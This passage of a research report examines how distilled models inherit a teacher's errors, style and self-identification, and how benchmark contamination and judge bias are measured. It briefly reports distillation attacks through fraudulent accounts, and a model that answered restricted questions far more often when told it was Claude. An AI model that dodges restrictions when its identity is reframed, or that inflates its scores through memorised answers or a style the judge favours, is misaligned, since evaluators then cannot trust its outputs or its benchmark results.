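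In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms, which are background jets mistaken for top-quark jets. The table shows the average number of false alarms for one student, a standard transformer, with three of the teachers, split by whether the teacher classified the jet correctly.

| Teacher | Teacher right: labels alone → distilled | Teacher wrong: labels alone → distilled |
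|---|---|---|
| ParT, the weakest | 185 → 87 | 329 → 372 |
| L-GATr-slim | 253 → 88 | 261 → 283 |
| ParT with pretraining, the strongest | 303 → 100 | 211 → 235 |

The strongest teacher mistook roughly 310 of about 200,000 background jets for top-quark jets. The student already made about two thirds of those mistakes when it trained on the labels alone, and about three quarters after distillation, so most of the mistakes they shared did not come from the teacher. Distillation added 24 of the teacher's mistakes to the student's and removed 203 others.

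Agarwal and colleagues also looked at jets on which two teachers disagreed. When one teacher raised a false alarm, its students were more likely to raise one too than the other teacher's students were. This makes it unlikely that distillation had simply made the students worse on difficult jets. A similar experiment with transcripts could train two copies of a student on different teachers' answers to the same questions, then check whether each copy repeats its own teacher's mistakes.

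The ratio of 203 removed mistakes to 24 added ones is a poor guide to what students learn from transcripts. These students had the true labels and the teacher's probabilities for 1.2 million training jets, and a transcript normally includes neither. Jet tagging also has only two possible answers, so when a student and its teacher are both wrong about a jet, they give the same wrong answer.

A low training loss does not mean that a student has avoided its teacher's errors. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed a mathematical model in which the correct output t₀ depends on a factor that the teacher's output t leaves out. If s is the student's output, the two errors are

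imitation error = ½ E[(t − s)²]

true error = ½ E[(t₀ − s)²]

where E is the average over inputs. Making the missing factor more important increased the true error but left the imitation error exactly the same. Likewise, a student could fit a transcript that ends in 12/25 just as closely as one that ends in 3/5.

### What wrong solutions do to other answers

A student can improve by training on solutions that reach the wrong answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 math solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, using only solutions with correct answers in one version and only solutions with wrong answers in another. Average accuracy on four math benchmarks rose from 56.7% before training to 66.3% with the correct solutions and 63.1% with the wrong ones.

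The order of the steps mattered much more than whether the details were correct. When the researchers replaced 70% of the digits in the correct solutions with random ones, the student still averaged 62.0%. When they shuffled two thirds of the reasoning steps instead, it averaged 57.2%, barely above its starting point.

Li, Cao and colleagues did not check whether the student repeated the wrong answers on the training questions. But their results suggest that a transcript with a wrong answer could make a student get that question wrong while helping it on others. A rise in the total score is therefore not evidence that the copied answers were correct.

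Students can also answer correctly where their teacher is wrong, at least on new questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. They looked at new questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model got right when trained on the true labels. The larger models trained on the smaller models' labels answered 71.9% of these correctly.

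A student trained on leaked transcripts is more likely to repeat a wrong answer than we would expect from the 71.9% figure, for two reasons. The leaked questions are ones it has trained on, and the students in this experiment returned to their earlier beliefs less often on training questions than on new ones. The experiment's training method also gave weight to the student's own confident predictions, which ordinary fine-tuning on transcripts does not do.

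*Hubble* (2025) planted questions from the WinoGrande test in some of the training data for a set of models built to study memorisation. Many WinoGrande questions have a nearly identical twin with the opposite answer, and the models did not carry over what they had learned from a planted question to its twin. This suggests that a test for copied mistakes should use the leaked wording. Planting wrong answers in the same way would test directly whether a student repeats them.

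### Mistakes that models share anyway

The main objection to using shared mistakes as evidence is that models often make the same mistakes without learning from each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares 71 models on 14,042 MMLU questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

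Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture. Two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. These two models were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions. Scattered transcripts could produce such agreement only if they covered almost all of those questions and were copied almost perfectly, so a common underlying model is a more plausible explanation.

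Nearly any two models would look suspicious if their wrong answers were compared with random choices. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) made this comparison for every pair among 37 models that had taken MMLU-Pro. The median pair's wrong answers matched at a rate 13 standard deviations above chance, and even the least similar pair was almost 3 standard deviations above it.

One reason is that a model's wrong answers can be very consistent. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages and with the options in random order. On three of them, it picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

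Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models' answers are, allowing for their accuracy, with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that two models give to each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and two models each give the correct one a probability of 90%. Independent models would agree about 81% of the time. If the observed agreement is 90%, κ is about 0.46. Among 130 models sorted by accuracy, κ was higher between the more accurate ones, even when they came from different developers.

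The base rate for current models may therefore be higher than 60%, like the 87% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. But the objection is much less serious if the developer has a copy of the student that was not trained on the transcripts. The copy has the same architecture and earlier training, so its answers already include most of the mistakes that the student and teacher would share anyway. Outsiders usually have no such copy and must estimate b from other models.

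### Thirty questions that the teacher missed

In the worked example from the previous section, the teacher missed 30 of the covered questions, and the student alone would miss 24 of these (80%). If two models that miss the same question give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the student would match the teacher's wrong answer on 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 questions without any copying.

With a copying rate of 0.6, the student copies 18 of the 30 wrong answers. It answers the other 12 questions on its own and, on average, misses 9.6 of them, giving the same wrong answer as the teacher on 5.8 of those. The expected total is therefore 23.8 matches. The table gives this total for other base rates and for a much lower copying rate.

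| Agreement when both are wrong | No copying | r = 0.05 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8.0 | 9.1 | 21.2 |
| 60% | 14.4 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| 87% | 20.9 | 21.3 | 26.4 |

An investigator who assumes that wrong answers are random would expect 8 matches and might treat 14 as evidence of copying, but a 60% base rate would explain all 14. At a copying rate of 0.05, which may be more realistic for a stray transcript, the expected increase is about one match or less.

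The test also needs questions that the teacher got wrong but that no transcript covered, because *ErrOPD* and the jet-tagging experiment show that students can carry a teacher's errors over to new inputs. If the student matches more of the teacher's mistakes on covered and uncovered questions alike, it has probably learned a general habit, such as putting the ball back in the bag. If the increase is much larger on the covered questions, the student has more likely memorised particular answers.

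### Methods from exam cheating

Exam authorities face a similar problem when two people's answer sheets look suspiciously alike. Error-similarity analysis, which Bellezza and Bellezza proposed in 1989, tests whether the two people chose the same wrong option unusually often on the questions they both got wrong.

Wollack's ω index, from 1997, counts every matching answer, right or wrong, and compares the total with what the suspected copier would be expected to produce independently. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, describe a version that treats the source's answers as fixed. If M is the number of matches and πᵢ is the probability that the suspect would independently choose the source's answer to question *i*, the index is

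z = (M − ∑ πᵢ) / √(∑ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ))

To estimate πᵢ, the method uses the suspect's ability θ and two fitted constants for each option *v*:

πᵢᵥ(θ) = exp(ξᵢᵥ + λᵢᵥθ) / ∑ₕ exp(ξᵢₕ + λᵢₕθ)

The constant ξ reflects how popular the option is, and λ reflects how its popularity changes with ability. This allows for wrong options that attract weak candidates but not strong ones. In simulations with data from 12 Colombian school exams, this version detected the most copying among the methods that kept false alarms at the intended rate.

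Treating the source's answers as fixed makes sense for transcripts, because the teacher gave them before the student trained on them. A developer who has a copy of the student that wasn't trained on the transcripts can estimate each πᵢ without a model of ability, by asking that copy question i many times.

In the example with a 60% base rate, every πᵢ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the standard deviation of the number of matches is 2.7. A copying rate of 0.6 then gives 23.8 expected matches and a z of about 3.4, which is strong evidence of copying. With a base rate of 87%, the same copying rate gives a z of only about 2.2.

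At a copying rate of 0.05 and a 60% base rate, the transcripts would need to cover about 3,300 questions that the teacher got wrong to reach a z of 3. A teacher with 85% accuracy would get that many wrong only if the transcripts covered about 22,000 questions, more than MMLU contains. The method can detect heavy copying but would probably miss the effect of stray transcripts.

Some matches are stronger evidence than others. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch students who copy homework answers from AI assistants. The researchers subtly changed the images in multiple-choice questions so that an assistant would tend to choose a particular wrong option, which they had picked at random. They ignored agreement on correct answers, since a well-prepared student can get everything right. Under their assumptions about how honest students answer, they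 could use 20 questions to identify at least 95% of the students who copied every answer, while wrongly flagging fewer than 8 in 10,000 others.

Their test compares the probability p of a match under copying with the probability q of a match under honest work. Each match multiplies the odds of copying by p/q, and each mismatch multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). In the transcript example, q is 0.48 and p is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.792, so each match multiplies the odds by 1.65 and each mismatch by 0.4. Together, 24 matches and 6 mismatches would multiply them by about 680. A match on a strange wrong answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a match on a tempting one such as 12/25. If the untrained copy would give the teacher's wrong answer only 5% of the time, a single match would multiply the odds by 12.4.

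Romero and colleagues warn that no such index can prove copying, because two people with similar educations tend to give similar answers. The same caution applies to models that learned from much of the same web text.

### Errors in the answer key

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can help identify where a leaked answer came from. Suppose the key to the bag question wrongly gives 2/5, the probability that the colours match. The student's likely answer then depends on whether it learned from the key or from the teacher's transcripts.

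| Source of the answer | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| The faulty key | 2/5 |
| A transcript with a correct solution | 3/5 |
| A transcript in which the teacher put the ball back | 12/25 |
| No leaked answer | 3/5, or 12/25 if the student makes that mistake itself |

An answer of 2/5 would be good evidence that the student had learned from the key, unless that mistake is common too. An answer of 3/5 would be evidence against the student having memorised the key, but the student could have learned it from a transcript or worked it out itself.

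No published study appears to have used faulty answer keys to distinguish a leaked key from leaked transcripts. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) offers a useful comparison, from a task in which models choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. It graded each model's answers to 4,861 questions three times, using the original key, a 2022 revision and a new key that expert reviewers had corrected further.

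| Model | Original key | 2022 revision | New key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

A model that had memorised the original key would have lost points when the key's errors were corrected. The three general-purpose models gained about 10 points, so they were clearly not just repeating that key. SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained on hand-labelled text, lost 1.4 points and may have learned some of the same labelling errors from its training data.

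The 2022 revision is a better test of memorisation than the new key, because experts making the new key reviewed only labels that a panel of GPT-5.5 variants had disputed. If GPT-5.5 had memorised a wrong label, the panel would probably have agreed with it, and the experts would not have checked it. The 2022 revision predates these models and accounts for more than 6 points of each one's gain.

Faulty answer keys can also create false evidence of copying. Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. An investigator who trusted the key would count those six as shared mistakes, so the key needs checking before anyone lists the questions the teacher missed.

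The most informative questions are those on which the answer key and the teacher are both wrong but give different answers, and these are likely to be rare. Suppose 4% of the answers in a 1,000-question key are wrong, transcripts cover 20% of the questions, and the teacher gets 15% wrong. If these three things are independent, about one covered question will have a wrong answer from both the key and the teacher, and those two answers might be the same.

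## Whether the student takes over the teacher's way of answering

A teacher's style appears in every reply it writes, whereas copied mistakes can only appear on questions the teacher got wrong. Style here means the features of a reply that can change without changing the answer. Researchers measure it by the reply's length, headings, lists, bold text, stock phrases, order of steps, how confident it sounds, and the name the model gives when asked what it is. Two teachers might both answer 3/5 to the bag question, one with a cheerful opening, a heading for each case and a closing summary, the other with two lines of arithmetic. Students trained on the two transcripts could get the same score but write very differently.

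### Students of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 50,000 of these conversations came from ShareGPT, so this is close to training on shared transcripts. The researchers then compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt and is a rough upper limit.

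| Measure | Before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's reply | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

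The students' tone stopped growing more confident within the first 20 million tokens, but their factual knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter student fell from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-parameter one from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Yet crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues had removed rating prompts that closely resembled the training data, so these ratings were mostly for answers to questions the students had not seen.

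Narrower training worked much better. Training on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions raised the larger student's score from 20 to 27. Transcripts full of test-like questions could therefore teach a student more than the same amount of ordinary conversation.

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) compared teachers on the same prompts. They had more than 50 open-weight models reply to the users' messages in WildChat, then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on one teacher's replies. The table gives formatting counts for the answers to 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

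| Model | Bold phrases | Bulleted lists | Third-level headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, teacher | 741 | 230 | 135 |
| Its student | 808 | 260 | 149 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, teacher | 406 | 116 | 22 |
| Its student | 331 | 109 | 32 |

The two students began as the same model, but one ended up using more than twice as much bold text as the other. The teachers' strengths carried over to the students much less. Feuer and Hegde compared both teachers and both students on six benchmarks, and the better teacher had the better student on only half of them, as chance would predict.

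### What reasoning models changed

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation mostly transfers style, but later experiments with worked reasoning have weakened that conclusion. Training on QwQ-32B-Preview's solutions made a student model better at math, but training on the same solutions with their steps out of order barely helped. So the order of steps, which looks like a matter of style, can be part of what makes a solution useful for training.

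The same is probably true of some of the phrasing. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared a distilled model with one trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled model often wrote words like "wait" and "maybe" and revisited earlier steps, while the other model almost never used those words. In a reasoning transcript, "wait" may come just before a correction, so a student that learns to use the word may also learn to check its work.

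A student may copy only its teacher's wording. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports that small students sometimes reproduce the form of long reasoning without its logic, repeating themselves and reconsidering until they reach the length limit without giving an answer. Only accuracy on new problems can show whether a student that reasons in its teacher's style has also gained the teacher's ability.

### Identifying the teacher from the text

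Models' styles differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one on 10,000 replies each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new replies 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 88.9% after they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, and 73.1% when they kept only the formatting. A classifier reached 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the replies, so part of the difference lies in their content. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses only 40 one-word answers to identify which of 94 models gave them, and is right 92.5% of the time.

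Sun and colleagues also tested whether these traits survive distillation. A classifier could distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from Gemma 2 9B with 96.5% accuracy. After the researchers trained both base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, the source of the fine-tuning data affected style much more than the base model did.

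Identifying an unknown teacher from its student is harder. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 on the outputs of five candidate teachers and found that text similarity was almost useless for picking the right one. Sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner-adjective-noun, worked better. A simple classifier using them was right about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

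Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, improved on this with a method called SCOUT. It counts runs of three to five parts of speech and builds an average profile for each candidate teacher T. For each prompt i, it measures the distance δᵢ between the reply of the student S and that profile. Some teachers write so generically that every model looks close to them, so SCOUT subtracts μᵢ, the other candidates' average distance from T on that prompt, and divides by σ, the spread of those distances:

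Z(S, T) = average over i of [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T)

The candidate with the lowest Z is the most likely teacher. Jang and colleagues applied SCOUT to twelve public models that various groups had developed from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT picked R1 for all twelve, on two sets of math prompts and two sets of conversation prompts, although ten of them had been trained further without any new R1 replies. It did not pick R1 for the two base models from before the distillation. In another experiment, it identified the teachers of 18 of 19 students trained on math and 15 of 19 trained on conversations. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, it did not name any other candidate as the teacher.

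These results are limited evidence about a model whose history is unknown. Jang and colleagues warn that close relatives of the teacher are hard to tell apart, that later fine-tuning can hide an earlier source, and that failing to detect a teacher does not prove the developer never used it. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can develop recognisable styles from a different random seed or order of training data alone, so a distinctive style need not come from a teacher.

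Resemblance between two models' answers also doesn't show which model learned from the other. Sun and colleagues left ChatGPT out of a classifier's training, then used the classifier on ChatGPT's replies. It attributed 55.9% of them to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic data, but that doesn't suggest ChatGPT learned from Phi-4.

### Models that give another model's name

The most obvious trace of another model is its name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misstated their identity. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 named the wrong developer at least once. Of those 11, five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, and the wrong answers were mostly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

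Deliberate distillation is one explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some developers buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

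Ordinary web text can also lead a model to misidentify itself. A model trained on thousands of pages in which an AI assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT may give that name because it is the most likely one. When iFlytek's Spark model appeared to name OpenAI as its maker, the company blamed widely used datasets that contain references to OpenAI. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found that current Claude and OpenAI models can identify their model family but not their exact version, and suggests that what they learn about themselves may come largely from text about earlier models.

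Li, Zhuang and colleagues favour a third explanation, hallucination, because the confused models' outputs differed greatly from those of the models they named. This is good evidence against a renamed copy but weaker evidence against training on another model's conversations, since a student can learn a name from a small part of its data and still write differently overall. Some misnaming is plainly accidental. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini once called itself Claude Instant, an old and much weaker model that OpenAI had little reason to copy.

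Two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, have recently been found to call themselves Claude at times. According to a press report reposted on SoylentNews, the researchers Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim found that GLM gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics sensitive in China, but to 85% when told it was Claude. Kimi's answers hardly changed. Berczi and Kim concluded that the models had absorbed something of Claude's identity, but called this "not proof of a distillation".

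The teacher's name is especially weak evidence when the transcripts answer benchmark questions. A worked solution to a probability problem rarely mentions the chatbot that wrote it, so a student could memorise hundreds of them without learning the teacher's name. A developer can also delete any sentences that contain the name.

### Exact answers and judged answers

When answers are graded against an exact key, style affects the score mainly through the format of the final answer. If the key lists 3/5 for the bag question and the grading program compares text literally, a student whose teacher usually wrote percentages may lose the point by writing 60%. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that a similar problem contributed to their students' losses, because conversational training data made the students less likely to answer in the form the tests required. A student that keeps reconsidering endlessly,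 as described in *Marco-o1 v2*, would also lose points, since a reply without a final answer scores zero.

On open-ended benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which rely on a judge model, a student can raise its score by writing in a way the judge prefers. Feuer and Hegde trained all their students on the same WildChat prompts, but the students' AlpacaEval scores ranged from 13.4 to 41.0 depending on the teacher, while their GPQA scores stayed between 28% and 31%. Two of the teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, were almost tied on AlpacaEval, but their students scored 41.0 and 24.9.

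Some of that gap probably reflects better replies. The judge tended to describe the Qwen student's answers as comprehensive and accurate, and the Llama student's as lacking something. The Llama teacher still beat the Qwen student overall, and the judge cited factual accuracy in most of the few cases where the teacher won after its own student had lost. A judge's high score can therefore reflect both real quality and a style the judge favors.

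### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, isolated the part that depends on the judge. Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards students that learned from the judge itself or from a related model. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of replies, and had the teachers judge the students against each other. If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, the preference leakage score for two teachers is

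AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

PLS(i, j) = ½ × {[WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i)}

Suppose each judge picks its own student in 60% of comparisons and the other student in 40%. Each student's average win rate across the two judges is then 50%. Its win rate from its own teacher is 10 points higher, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. If the judges agreed completely, the score would be zero. The table gives the measured scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

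| Student | Teachers, also acting as judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |

A score of 28.7% corresponds to win rates of about 64% and 36% if the two judges are equally biased. The bias is substantial for some pairs of models and almost absent for others. All the large scores involve Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama mostly agreed about each other's students.

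The effect also weakens when the judge is less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% when the teachers themselves judged, 8.9% with judges from the same series of models and 2.8% with judges from an older series. The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and there was no clear threshold below which it vanished. It was stronger in smaller students, whereas larger models generally memorise leaked answers more easily. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting.

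To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite the replies while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing stylistic features cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes cut it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, so style explains only part of the bias. When asked to pick out their own students' replies, the judges did about as well as guessing, so they did not seem to favour those students because they recognised them. However, a small trained classifier could sort the three students' replies with 82.4% accuracy.

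Math questions showed the least preference leakage, and writing and programming questions showed more. A judge's bias is therefore a minor concern for leaked problems like the bag question, even if a model grades the answers.

### The question or the manner

A student trained on chat datasets may score higher on an open-ended benchmark because it has already seen the requests, many of which appear in those datasets, or because it writes like a model that the judge prefers. Li, Sun and colleagues found that Vicuna's three versions ranked 1.33 places higher on average on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a GPT-4 judge, than in the human votes of Chatbot Arena. They attribute this to preference leakage, because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT. But ShareGPT, which supplied Vicuna's training data, also overlaps with 19.2% of AlpacaEval, and the rankings don't show how much each cause contributed.

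Other results suggest that the manner of answering usually matters more than having seen the questions. All the students in the preference leakage experiment saw the same prompts, so having seen a question cannot by itself explain why two judges disagreed about the students. The Tülu 3 model scored about 5 points lower on AlpacaEval when trained without its WildChat conversations, although these overlapped with less than 5% of that benchmark. Memory of the requests could explain the whole drop only if it had turned a loss into a win on nearly every overlapping request.

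The same experiments show that students pick up a teacher's style from conversations unrelated to a benchmark and then use it when answering benchmark questions. A model that solves a GPQA problem in Claude's style may therefore have learned from some of Claude's text, but the style is no evidence that it saw that problem.

An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly splitting an open-ended benchmark into halves A and B and training three versions of a student. The first version would get no text from the teacher. The second would get the teacher's replies to unrelated questions, and the third would get the same number of replies, including some to questions in half A. The scores below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

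| Training data | Half A | Half B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the teacher | 20 | 20 |
| Teacher's replies to unrelated questions | 34 | 34 |
| Same, but with replies to half A included | 41 | 36 |

Learning from the teacher in general adds 14 points here. Training on half A adds 7 more points on half A and 2 on half B. The student never saw half B, so those 2 points come from practice with this kind of request. The gain from having seen the particular questions is therefore 7 − 2, or 5 points. Regrading the answers with a judge unrelated to the teacher would show how much of the 14 points was preference leakage.

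As a second test, researchers could compare the student's reply to each question in half A with the transcript it trained on and with a new reply from the same teacher. Both are in the teacher's style, so if the student had learned only that style, its replies should be about equally similar to both. If its replies were consistently closer to the transcripts, the student would have memorized those particular texts.

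Nobody appears to have published either comparison for shared transcripts. Gudibande and colleagues compared their students' answers with fresh replies from ChatGPT, which is half of what the second test needs, but they did this to measure imitation, not memory. The contamination experiment with QwQ-32B's solutions had the leaked and unleaked halves that the first test needs, but no separate accuracy figures for each half.

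## Finding and removing answers that came from transcripts

A developer can search the training data for leaked answers before training, or check the finished model's behaviour for signs of them afterwards. Searching the data is more direct, but outsiders usually cannot do it, and the common methods work best on questions that someone pasted word for word.

### Filters on training data

Most filters look for sequences of words that a training example shares with a test question. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe one such filter in detail. Rufus-Air is a model from Amazon, fine-tuned on about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. Its developers screened the examples like this:

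1. Take about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test question.
2. Join all the turns of a training conversation, including the model's replies, into one lowercase text.
3. Search that text for each phrase.
4. If at least half of one question's phrases turn up, drop the whole conversation.

Because this procedure searches every turn, it can find a question that appears only in the teacher's reply. A question can appear only there when a user uploads a screenshot, which a text filter can't read, and the teacher copies out the problem before solving it. Lambert and colleagues searched only the users' messages, so they would have missed it. If the teacher goes straight to the solution, this procedure misses the question too.

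The filter easily catches a question pasted word for word. The bag question has 22 words, so it contains 15 eight-word phrases. If a user changes 3 red balls to 4, the filter still matches 11 of the 15 phrases and drops the conversation. If the user instead retypes "Someone draws two" as "You draw two", only 6 phrases (40%) match, and the conversation stays in the training data. The filter can still catch a longer question after more changes, but a translation usually leaves no phrase intact. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded and translated test questions that word matching misses, and it scored as well as far larger models.

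For math and science benchmarks, Chang and colleagues added a search by meaning and read the closest matches themselves. Word matching had found 26 pairs in which a training example matched a test problem. The search by meaning found another 42, even though most of the 68 pairs involved exact or lightly reformatted copies of AIME 2024 problems. Word matching may have missed these pairs partly because people can type the same formula in several ways.

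Filters also produce false alarms. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, word matching flagged 11,874 examples because they shared standard testing code with a single task. The developers judged these harmless and kept them. Altogether they removed 4,187 examples, less than 0.05% of the total, and acknowledge that such filters cannot rule out all leakage.

Dropping the whole conversation is important because deleting only the matching question would leave the worked solution in the data, and supervised fine-tuning normally trains on the solution.

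The filter searches for the question's words, so it still misses solutions posted without the question. Searching for the answer instead would not work because an answer such as "3/5" appears on too many unrelated pages.

### Detectors for finished models

Outsiders usually have to test the model itself. Wang and colleagues tried ten detection methods on the models they had contaminated with QwQ-32B's solutions. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked question gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unleaked one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

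Before reinforcement learning, several detection methods worked on the student that started as an ordinary chat model. The best, LiRA, averaged 89% across the six benchmarks, but the tester needs data like the model's training data to use it. Three simpler methods, which use only the probabilities the model gives to its own text, averaged about 73%. The other six ranged from 50% to 66%. After reinforcement learning, the better methods were less accurate, even though most of the score gain remained.

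Almost every detector performed close to chance on models that could already reason at length before the leak. LiRA averaged 59%. A negative result from these detectors is therefore very weak evidence that a reasoning model never trained on the test.

Leaked questions are hard to tell from unleaked ones for two reasons. First, testers normally have the question and the official answer but not the teacher's reply, so they have to examine replies that the student writes itself. A reasoning model can solve the same problem in many ways, and it may remember the answer without reproducing the text it trained on. Second, the student becomes more confident on the unleaked questions, which makes the two groups look alike.

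Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* that existing detection methods fail when the tester has only the question but work well when the tester also has the training reply. Shared transcripts could therefore be easier to detect than private distillation data, because an auditor could take a transcript from ShareChat or *sharetrawl* and measure the probability the student model assigns to that exact reply.

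For testers without the reply, Zhang and colleagues propose a score that uses the first 300 tokens of the student's own answer:

score = (1/E) ∑ᵢ max(0, τ − pᵢ)^α

Here pᵢ is the probability the student gave to token i, τ is a high reference probability, E is the number of tokens below τ, and α adjusts the weight of small shortfalls. A low score means the student gave unusually high probabilities to nearly every token, which suggests it trained on the question. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, the method's AUROC was 91.8%. With the score cutoff set to flag 1% of unseen questions, it caught 47% of seen ones. This student also started as an ordinary chat model, so the result is consistent with the near-chance results for models that already reasoned well.

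Those rates would make the method useful for a large leak but not a small one. If transcripts covered 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, the method would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 8. If they covered only 10, it would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 10. Counting wrong answers that the student shares with a suspected teacher has a similar weakness, because it needs many leaked errors.

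### Continuation tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses another approach, the continuation test, in which a base model keeps writing after it has answered a question. The test covered four models and 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a larger version of GPQA Diamond, with the correct answers. MiMo-V2.5-Base, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, wrote out 73.8% of HumanEval with the official code.

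The recited solutions appear to be the benchmarks' official ones. For HumanEval, the test counted a solution only if it was the official code. For GSM8K, it required only the question and the final number, so a chatbot's solution could have counted. However, the GSM8K solutions printed in the paper are the short official ones, not the longer explanations that chatbots usually write.

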